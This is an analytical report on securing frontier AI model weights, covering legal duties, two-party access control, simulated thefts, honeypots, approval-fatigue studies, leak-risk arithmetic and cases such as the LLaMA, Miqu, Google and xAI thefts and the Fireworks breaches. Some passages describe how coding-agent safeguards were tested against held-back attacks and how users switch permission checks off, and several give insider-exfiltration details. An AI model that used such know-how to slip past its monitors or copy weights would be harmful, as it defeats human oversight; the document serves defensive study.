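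The national law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would mainly impose duties on large developers, and one of its thresholds is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California already allows developers to follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the state accepts the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter.

### What the law adds, and compliance on paper

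The clearest advantage of a legal duty over an internal procedure is that companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments when models improve or competition grows. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly for this reason. Under SB 53, a company would have to publish and justify a material change to its legal framework, such as the insider exclusion of May 2025. The law would have made little difference in that case, because Anthropic had already published the change and its reasons, but it matters more for a company that would rather not disclose such changes.

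The law's protection also depends on which document a commitment is in. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The duty to comply applies to the framework, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to drop. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that falsely claimed to use two-party control could still be breaking the law, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

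If the law holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, they also have a reason to write them vaguely, because the law can end up punishing the company with the better procedure. Suppose one company promises that two people will approve every request for the weights and that permissions will expire after four hours. Another promises "access controls appropriate to the risk". If an approver does not answer at night and an engineer goes ahead alone, the first company has broken its framework, while the second probably has not, even if it never had an approver.

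Templates can make this problem worse, because a company can fill one in much faster than it can build the controls it describes. For example, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers sample wording and placeholder sections for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the European code's safety and security chapter, but METR does not present it as an ideal framework or guarantee that it fully meets the code. Such templates do help new developers and make frameworks easier to compare.

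Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by deciding what a framework must specify. For access to weights, it should state how many people can make a request, who approves it, when permission expires and who can waive any of these rules. The company should have to publish any material change to the framework before it takes effect, except in an emergency. It should also report the number of waivers to a regulator in confidence, since a public count might help an attacker. A company that waived its second approval 40 times in three months would then have to explain why to the regulator.

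## Testing whether the procedure works

A company can follow its access procedure exactly, report every waiver to a regulator and still not know whether the procedure would stop a thief. The absence of any known theft so far is weak evidence that it would. Thefts are rare, so the company has had few chances to see its controls fail. Copying the weights also leaves the original file in place, so the company may never notice a theft.

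Suppose a company knows of no theft in five years. If its true risk of theft were 45% a year, it would still have about a 5% chance of going five years without one, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only risks higher than that. If the company would notice only half of all thefts, the record is compatible with a risk of 90% a year. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk. A company with excellent security and a company that has been lucky can have the same record, so both need to create their own evidence that their security works.

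### Simulated attacks

In a simulated attack, or red-team exercise, people working for the company try to steal the weights. RAND introduces these exercises at its second security level, where outside reviews are mandatory. At the third level, it calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team gets this access because RAND wants companies at this level to assume that an attacker is an insider or has studied the system longer than its developers have.

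In the most useful exercise for two-party control, the company asks an engineer who can request the weights to pretend to steal them, and tells only a few supervisors. The engineer gives a plausible but false reason for the request, gets approval, and then tries to send out a dummy file as large as the model. The dummy contains random numbers, so the company loses nothing if it gets out. A single run can test the approver, the log, the alarm and the outbound data cap. In a second run, the approver should also take part in the simulated theft, so that the company can see which controls still work when two people collude.

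Supervisors should score each step separately. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation in which staff had to notice planted errors and avoid hazards when giving a drug. They noticed or avoided a median of six out of eight, but completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check. A single overall score would not have shown how little of the double-check they completed.

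A successful simulated theft proves that the weights can be stolen, but a failed one is only weak evidence that they are secure. If ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about one in four, even if all ten were equally good. The red team also will not threaten an engineer's family or offer anyone a real million dollars, so the exercise reveals little about how staff would respond to extortion or bribery.

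Defenders may also learn to stop only the attacks they have already seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a way to check for this, although it tested software that blocks dangerous commands from the company's coding agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic some successful attacks and held back others. The improved software caught about half of the held-back attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. A company testing its controls on access to weights can do the same by having the red team return with a method that the security staff have not seen.

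Anthropic says it has used red-team exercises and outside penetration testers to look for weaknesses in how it protects model weights. Its 2025 report mentions these tests but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how far the testers got.

### Decoy files and log audits

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or system that looks valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so even a single access is worth investigating. RAND calls for decoys at its third level, and Anthropic uses them. Decoys are good at revealing an intruder who is exploring the network. They are much less likely to catch an engineer who works with the real weights and knows where they are.

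If nobody has triggered a decoy for a year, there may have been no intruders, or the alarm may be broken. A tester should therefore open each decoy from time to time and record whether anyone responds. For research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps", in which the company plants false information to help it trace a leak to its source, though only after the information has escaped.

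Auditors can sample approved sessions and compare each engineer's stated reason with what the engineer read. They can also go through the storage system's own record of who read the weights and check that each read has a matching approval. The second check is more valuable because it can find people who avoided the procedure.

Sampling works better against slow thefts than fast ones. An auditor who reads a random 5% of sessions has a 5% chance of picking the only session a thief needs. If the thief needs 20 sessions, the chance of picking at least one is 64%, though the auditor still has to recognise it as part of a theft. An audit also can't find anything the attacker kept out of the logs. RAND's third level therefore adds frequent searches for signs that an intruder is already inside, and comparisons of each machine's settings with a clean reference copy.

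Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory vacations and job rotation at the fourth level of their scale for know-how, partly because problems can surface when the usual person is away. This should also work for weights, since an administrator who has been hiding an unofficial copy or approving a friend's requests will find that harder to conceal if a colleague does the job for two weeks.

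### Response times, refusals and exceptions

To measure response time, a tester does something suspicious, such as reading the whole model during a session approved for only one part of it. The company records when the alarm went off, when a person looked at it and when someone cut the connection. The detection time runs from the suspicious act to the cut connection, and the outbound data cap has to be low enough that copying the model out would take longer than that.

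The slowest responses matter more than the average because a thief can choose when to act. Suppose the company runs 20 drills, and 18 end within 30 minutes, but two on a Sunday night take nine hours. The median is still within 30 minutes, but a well-informed thief will choose a Sunday night.

The drill should continue until someone has cut the connection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that stopping machines in an AI data centre wastes costly computing time, which complicates decisions about containing an attack. An analyst may be fairly sure a theft is under way and still hesitate to interrupt a training run. If the drill ends when the analyst recognises the attack, the company won't measure that hesitation.

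If approvers refuse 2% of requests, the other 98% may be honest, or the approvers may not be reading them. A company can find out by planting requests that an attentive approver ought to refuse. If approvers refuse 27 of 30 planted requests, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a plausible range of about 73% to 98%. The company also needs to know how many honest requests approvers refuse, since someone who refuses everything would catch every planted one. Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, because approvers could meet it by turning down honest colleagues.

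A company should record how many exceptions to the procedure it has and how long each has been open. Ten exceptions that last two days each add up to 20 days of exposure, while a single exception forgotten for 400 days adds 400. In 2025, Anthropic planned to improve its metrics for how promptly it resolves exceptions. The number of exceptions may fall only because staff have stopped registering them. The log audit can help detect this by finding sessions that had neither an approval nor a registered exception.

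### Outside audits

An outside auditor has less reason than a company's own staff to overlook problems. Anthropic reports that outside audits of its first ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improving it. It also holds several general security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001.

These certifications give only limited information about how well weights are protected. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including these two, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, and concluded that the standards were not designed for such facilities. For example, developers save "checkpoints" during training so that they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and the foundation found that the standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints. Many familiar defences inspect traffic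 entering and leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between its own machines.

The foundation still considers the standards effective for the systems they were written for, and would extend them rather than replace them. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company manages ordinary accounts and software updates properly. To learn whether someone could steal a checkpoint, an outsider has to ask which copies the auditor examined and whether the auditor or the company chose them.

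### Approving out of habit

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Several recent studies have measured it among people who supervise AI agents. These supervisors approve software's actions rather than a colleague's request for weights, but the problem is similar because nearly every request is harmless and refusing one interrupts the work.

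In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

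Anthropic used the study to support replacing these prompts with its own automatic checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer guarding a valuable model. Even so, the catch rate would have to rise a lot before an approval step deserved much trust. The decline over a session suggests that the number of requests matters, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

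Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest the same. Users of its coding agent reject 3% of the agent's individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may pay more attention to an occasional substantial question than to a stream of small ones, though plans may also need more correction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

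Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven months of reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Requests probably spent longer in a queue, so a long wait is not good evidence of careful review.

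The reviewers may have had good reason to approve more, since the agents may have improved and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. The code changes stayed about the same size, though, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The drop in comments fits habit better than a considered increase in trust, but it is not conclusive.

The information on the screen also makes a difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests from an AI agent. Some harmful requests looked innocent on their own, such as sending an approved recipient a report that the agent had built from forbidden data.

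| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

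Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of the final statement is uncertain, because the study was small and exploratory, and the adjusted difference could plausibly be zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers did no better with the statement than with the log, approving seven of 30 requests in each case. This matters for model weights because an insider could spread a theft over many requests that each look reasonable. An approver should therefore see the engineer's recent sessions and the destination of any data, as well as the current request.

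Nurses' double-checks are closer to two-party control, because one professional checks another's work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, however, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but the article also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks are better than one.

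An independent check on access to weights means the approver opens the original fault report instead of reading the engineer's summary. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else look into long runs of approvals. Perhaps most importantly, the company should not use the same approval screen for trivial matters, because an approver who sees 50 requests a day instead of two a month will probably stop reading them.

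### The chance of at least one leak

A small risk per person can add up to a large risk for the company. Let *p* be the chance that one person with access leaks the weights in a given year, and let *n* be the number of person-years of access, which is the number of people multiplied by the number of years. If each person-year carries the same risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

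1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose 200 people have access for five years, so *n* is 1,000, and *p* is 0.1%. The chance of at least one leak is then 63%. If friction cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance falls to 9.5%. If the company also limits access to 20 people, it falls to 1%. These inputs are illustrative, and the values of *p* don't come from measurements at a real AI company.

Reducing the number of people from 200 to 20 without changing *p* also gives 9.5%. A company can count the people with access exactly but can only guess how much a new procedure has reduced *p*, so cutting the number of people is the more certain gain. However, *p* may rise, because the remaining 20 people will each handle more requests and a foreign intelligence service will have a shorter list of people to recruit.

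The effect of a second approver depends heavily on how well that person does the job. Suppose 200 people have access for five years, 0.1% of them try to steal the weights each year, and each thief needs one approval. If every honest approver refuses and the system picks a dishonest one 0.5% of the time, the chance of a leak is about 0.5%. If the approvers are all honest but miss 86.4% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is 58%, barely better than with no approver. The real figure for a well-run procedure is probably far from both, and the way to find it is to plant bad requests and count how many are approved.

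Collusion breaks the assumption that people act independently. In the earlier example of an engineer who can choose among 50 colleagues, there was a 22% chance that at least one of them would help. If the engineer can find that person, the five-year risk rises from 0.5% to about 20%, even if every other approver is attentive.

Laboratory experiments on bribery also give some reason to doubt that a second approver always helps. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that requiring two people to make a decision increased corrupt behaviour. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the rule to the people offering bribes and found that it had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. These games differ greatly from stealing a model, where one honest colleague can end the plot and the thieves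 may go to prison, so the results are a reason to test for collusion rather than to abandon the second approver.

A flaw in the shared approval software is another risk. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance each year of breaking the software and taking the weights. Over five years, this raises the risk for the company with 20 people from 1% to about 10.5%. Most of that risk doesn't depend on how many employees have access, so cutting access further would achieve little.

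Two checks can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused 15% of those 937 commands (137), but only 5% of the 116 that the checker missed (six). Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore slightly underestimate how many dangerous commands got past both checks. The difference was small here because the testers caught so few, but it could matter more with two good checks.

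Shared circumstances can also have the opposite effect. If a pay dispute tempts many people in the same year, but the average risk over time is unchanged, leaks will tend to cluster. The formula then overstates the chance of at least one leak but understates the chance of several.

### What the procedure costs

The most direct drawback is the time people spend waiting. If 40 engineers each make one request a month and wait 3.9 hours, together they wait 156 hours a month. If the wait grows to 13.5 hours, as it did for the code reviewers, they wait 540 hours. Many of them can do something else in the meantime, so the company should record how often the wait actually stopped work. Delays can cost more when they also leave machines idle. A thousand chips that rent for $2 an hour each would cost $27,000 over 13.5 idle hours.

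Lost output is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted its automatic checker, people who used the checker submitted about 25% more code changes. This figure gives some idea of how much repeated prompts can slow people down, but it comes from the company selling the product. The most productive engineers may also have adopted the checker sooner, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more useful work.

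Friction also weakens security when staff find ways around it. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent started with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users chose "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

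Engineers who need the weights usually can't switch off two-party control, but they can ask for the longest possible session, do several colleagues' work under one approval, or keep an unofficial copy for next time. Comparing the hours granted with the hours used helps reveal these workarounds. If engineers regularly ask for four hours and read the weights for 20 minutes, they may be asking for extra time to avoid filling in the form again. Making requests easier could then improve security, because the company could grant shorter sessions.

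Experts disagree about whether the benefits of strong security measures justify their drawbacks for a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in security and AI around a workshop in May 2025, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. Measures that would seriously reduce productivity, hamper collaboration or change an organisation's culture were highly controversial. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security was expensive.

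The experts also disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding rooms against electronic eavesdropping. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought they were essential for defending against foreign states.

The study was about research know-how, and RAND expects protecting that to interfere with work more than protecting weights. People may therefore disagree less about weights, although RAND's experts already disagreed in 2024 about limits on access and outbound data.

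The disagreement depends on how much damage a leak would do, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example of 200 researchers, the procedure costs $6 million a year, or $30 million over five years. If it cuts the five-year chance of a leak from 63% to 9.5%, a reduction of about 54 percentage points, it is worthwhile when a leak would do more than about $56 million of damage. A company that counts only lost sales may estimate less damage than that for an older model, while someone who expects the thief to use a powerful model to build weapons will estimate far more. Better measurements of waiting time won't settle how much damage a leak would do, but they can show when a cheaper procedure would stop just as many thefts.

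### Evidence to ask for

A regulator, insurer or customer judging a company's procedure should ask for:

- the results of recent simulated thefts, including one by a cooperating insider and one by two people working together, with how far each got
- the number of bad requests the company planted, and the share of both planted and honest requests that approvers refused
- the slowest response in drills at night and on weekends, as well as the median
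- a comparison of every recorded reading of the weights with the approvals, by someone who does not run the access system
- the number of people who can request access, and the hours they were granted and used
- a list of open exceptions, with the date each one began and the person responsible for closing it
- the scope of any outside audit, including whether it covered checkpoints, backups and copies held by cloud partners
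- waiting times for approval, and the workarounds that staff have reported or auditors have found

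## What known leaks and thefts show about each kind of control

AI companies rarely publish the results of their simulated thefts, so outsiders learn most from real losses. Model weights leaked from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. Employees with legitimate access also took other AI secrets from Google, according to prosecutors, and from xAI, according to the company. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's closed weights, although hackers had reached some customers' models at a smaller company, Fireworks AI.

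### LLaMA: approval to download

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA under a research licence. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it was available to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Meta judged applications case by case and gave successful applicants the weights, not just a way to query the model.

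LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that on 3 March someone posted a torrent, a link for sharing large files between users' computers, on the anonymous forum 4chan. Copies spread quickly, and CyberScoop noted that somebody proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

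Meta's procedure checked who the applicants were but could not control what they did with the file on their own computers. The risk of a leak also grew with the number of recipients. If Meta had approved 300 people and each had a 1% chance of passing the model on, the chance of at least one leak would have been 95%. Careful vetting would therefore have done little to prevent a leak unless Meta had also kept the list very short.

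The leaker announced the leak, so Meta did not need an alarm to discover it. Meta may also have had a good lead on the leaker's identity, because Analytics India Magazine reported that the files contained a unique identifier code meant for tracking down leakers. Such a code identifies the account that downloaded the file, which may not belong to the person who posted it. In the first few days, the magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted, and the torrent still worked.

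The licence restrained some people. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca, and *Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the leak, reports that they withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anonymous forum users, who had no reputation to protect, did not wait for permission. Meta may not have considered secrecy essential, since it published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, later that year.

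### Mistral: a customer's employee

In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Some users suspected that Mistral had released it on purpose.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then explained on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. His statement, quoted by VentureBeat, described the file as a watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had therefore done little to make copying slow or difficult. Whatever the customer had promised, Mistral relied on it to control its own staff.

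Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" suggests that the employee was not after money, though Mensch had an interest in making the leak sound harmless. Friction works best on people with weak motives, so more of it at the customer's end might have prevented this leak.

The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise its model and trace the copy to a customer, but Mensch's statement does not establish that it did. Either way, people had already downloaded and tested the file. The model was built on Llama 2, so part of what leaked was already public, and Mistral lost the secrecy of its own further training.

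The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it used fewer bits for each weight. This fits RAND's advice to assume that a thief will take a compressed file, although it is unclear who compressed this one. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is 35 gigabytes. An employee could send that over a 100-megabit-a-second office connection in about 47 minutes or carry it out on a cheap portable drive.

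### Trade-secret law and the Google engineer

Trade-secret law was the main law in the Google and xAI cases. In the United States, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A thief can face prison, and the owner can sue. Unlike an export ban, trade-secret law leaves the owner free to send the information anywhere.

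Closed weights seem to fit this definition well, but a company that kept them on an ordinary shared drive might struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable measures. Approvals, logs and restricted access therefore help with a later lawsuit as well as with security. They help less once the weights have been published, because the owner can still pursue the thief but will find it much harder to argue that a stranger who downloads a widely shared file has taken a secret.

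Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents about the company's AI computing systems, not model weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists designs for Google's own AI chips, a custom networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors dated the uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

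Google's controls therefore failed for about 19 months to keep the files inside the company. The exact upload dates suggest that some record existed, but a record is of limited use if nobody acts on it during the copying. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's identification card several times so that Ding would appear to be at the office while he was in China. The same trick could work with the hardware key in an access procedure.

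An outbound data cap would not have helped much. Prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, they would total 200 megabytes. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would delay the copying of a one-terabyte model for months, but 200 megabytes could leave in 33 minutes. The case is therefore better evidence about protecting know-how than about protecting weights.

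In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* lists maximum penalties of 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, which add up to 175 years.

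Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the conviction in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023, after the uploads had ended. The most serious charge therefore failed because prosecutors could not prove Ding's purpose, even though they could prove what he had taken. They could face the same difficulty with an engineer who copies weights first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

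The judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release for the seven remaining counts, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The prison term was nearly twice the top of the standard sentencing range of zero to six months, but less than a seventieth of the theoretical maximum.

The deterrence formula should therefore use the likely sentence, not the maximum. The hypothetical employee described earlier could sell the weights for $1 million and had a 45% chance of arrest. If that person expects an arrest to lead to a year in prison, which they consider as bad as losing $1 million, and to $189,000 in payments, the expected penalty is about $535,000, too little to deter the sale. Courts might punish a theft of frontier weights more severely, but no such case has tested this.

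Ding is appealing, so his punishment may not be final, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions can make it harder for him to profit from the files, but they can't show whether anyone else has a copy or remove what he remembers. A document he circulated for his Chinese company, Zhisuan, described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

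At sentencing the judge called the theft systematic and brazen, but in the August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the second description is fair, Google looks worse, because a disorganised thief kept taking confidential files for nearly a year.

### xAI's former engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across all of the company's technology. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that he uploaded the material to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned.

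xAI was much quicker than Google, since it went to court 34 days after the alleged upload. It also had a suspect it could question. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and said he had tried to cover his tracks. These are one side's allegations, and they do not establish that he took weights. If they are accurate, xAI could investigate afterwards but had not prevented an engineer with very broad access from copying the material.

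The court tried to recover the data as well as compensate the company. In early September the judge ordered Li to hand over his personal devices and cloud accounts within three days, according to 21CTO's *Why Is xAI Blocking Its Ex‑Engineer From Joining OpenAI?*. The order also barred him from AI work at OpenAI until investigators confirmed they had recovered and deleted all the stolen data.

Such an order has a reasonable chance of working when one known person holds the copy, lives within the court's jurisdiction and has a career to lose. Li had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares, so he had money that a court could award to the company. But more than five weeks passed between the alleged upload and the order, long enough to make many more copies. Investigators can search every account they know about and still miss a copy on an offline drive.

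xAI had less success against Li's prospective employer. It sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. The judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. xAI amended its complaint and lost again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, the judge considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring.

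These rulings protect ordinary job changes, which seems right. They also mean that to sue a company for using stolen weights, the owner needs evidence against that company, not just against the thief. A watermark in the weights could supply some of that evidence.

### Reported attacks in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Google's security researchers had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, the skilled and often state-backed hackers who stay inside a network for long periods (Google, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, 2026). By September, they described attackers ranging from state-sponsored spies to extortion gangs who increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* places this increase in the second quarter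 of the year.

Some of those attacks succeeded. SecurityBrief US reports that Google cited thefts of proprietary models, prompts and source code from organisations in health care, government, media and technology. A hospital's proprietary model may be a small program for reading scans, so these thefts are weak evidence of how well a leading AI company guards a terabyte of weights. Google also sells security services and sees only some of the world's break-ins.

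The October 2026 break-ins at Fireworks AI are more relevant because the company runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders first used internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks later confirmed this had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks also listed model weights among the compromised data.

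Fireworks has not publicly identified those models. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that at least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so some of the weights on Fireworks's systems were already public. A customer's fine-tuned version could still be secret and valuable, but nothing disclosed so far shows that the intruders obtained a leading developer's closed model.

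On 24 October intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day but lost customer data anyway. A one-day response protects a one-terabyte file only if a data cap keeps the outgoing rate below about 12 megabytes a second, and it does almost nothing to protect something as small as a password.

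Small secrets such as access keys also caused some of the most visible damage. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Fireworks exposed an access key, and an attacker used it to copy data from Cursor, which makes coding software. That data contained more credentials, and the attacker eventually placed a malicious extension in Cursor's online marketplace. A company that gives a partner access to its weights should expect attackers to target the partner's keys too.

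In other incidents in 2026, people used or imitated closed models without stealing the weights. The contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission only queried it. Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories were collecting answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough that no single account need have looked unusual.

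Trade-secret law is poorly suited to distillation, because a company that sells its model's answers to the public can hardly claim that those answers are secret. The Next Web calls it an open question whether existing trade-secret rules apply. The company may have a better claim that the laboratories broke its terms of use or opened accounts under false names, but it would have to enforce that claim against companies in China.

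### Whether procedures catch and laws punish

The table compares the five main cases. It omits columns for prevention and deterrence because both failed in every case, assuming xAI's allegations are true.

| Case | Did friction delay it? | How did it come to light? | Did the law punish anyone? | Did anyone recover the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | For about a week | The leaker posted it | No penalty known | No, they spread publicly |
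| Mistral, 2024 | Apparently very little | The leaker posted it, and Mistral confirmed the source | No penalty known | No, they spread publicly |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | It did not stop nearly a year of uploads | Evidence of the uploads emerged later | Almost a year in prison, under appeal | Not established |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | No sign of it | xAI confronted him after he left | Court order barring some work | Ordered, but not confirmed |
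| Fireworks, October 2026 | Unknown | Suspicious activity, on the same day in the later breach | No penalty known | No sign of it |

The evidence that procedures catch the people responsible for leaks and thefts is mixed. Meta and Mistral learned of their leaks because somebody published the files, and a spy or a competitor would have kept quiet. Identifiers and logs seem more useful for finding out who was responsible than for noticing the loss. Laws can punish those people, but neither laws nor procedures seem able to recall a copy, and even where a company noticed quickly, the data had already gone.

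The law has also rarely led to punishment in these cases. The only known prison sentence came more than four years after the first upload, and prosecutors needed a named suspect in the United States to get it. Nobody has publicly named the intruders at Fireworks, and Meta apparently did not pursue the LLaMA leaker in the first days, when it may have had an identifier to work from. The law did influence people who wanted to comply with it, such as the Stanford team, but a thief can ignore a licence.

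Published weights cannot be recalled, but it may be possible to recover stolen weights if a single thief has not yet passed the file on. A court can seize devices, freeze accounts and threaten prison for contempt, though it can never be certain that it has found every copy. Quick detection is therefore valuable even after the weights have been stolen. A company can prepare for the first days after a theft by preserving its logs, getting employees' agreement to searches of any devices they use for work, and having lawyers ready to ask for an emergency order.

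### How little five cases can prove

The public hears mostly about failures. If a procedure discourages an engineer from copying the weights, there is no leak to report, and often even the company does not know. Five known losses could mean that controls stopped half of ten attempts or 99% of 500. These two possibilities would support opposite conclusions about slow procedures, and we cannot determine from the known cases which is correct.

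Most of the failures also involved weaker protection than leading developers now claim to have. Meta and Mistral gave the weights to outsiders, while Ding and Li already had access to the material they allegedly took. Most of that material was probably far smaller than a frontier model. In no known case did a thief defeat both two-party control and a strict data cap. The cases are good evidence that trusting recipients with the weights is risky, but only weak evidence about how secure the weights would be if a company kept them inside and guarded them.

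These cases also don't test a legal ban on transferring weights. Meta relied on a licence, while prosecutors and xAI relied on laws against theft. The June 2026 directive was a ban, but no one has accused Anthropic of breaking it.

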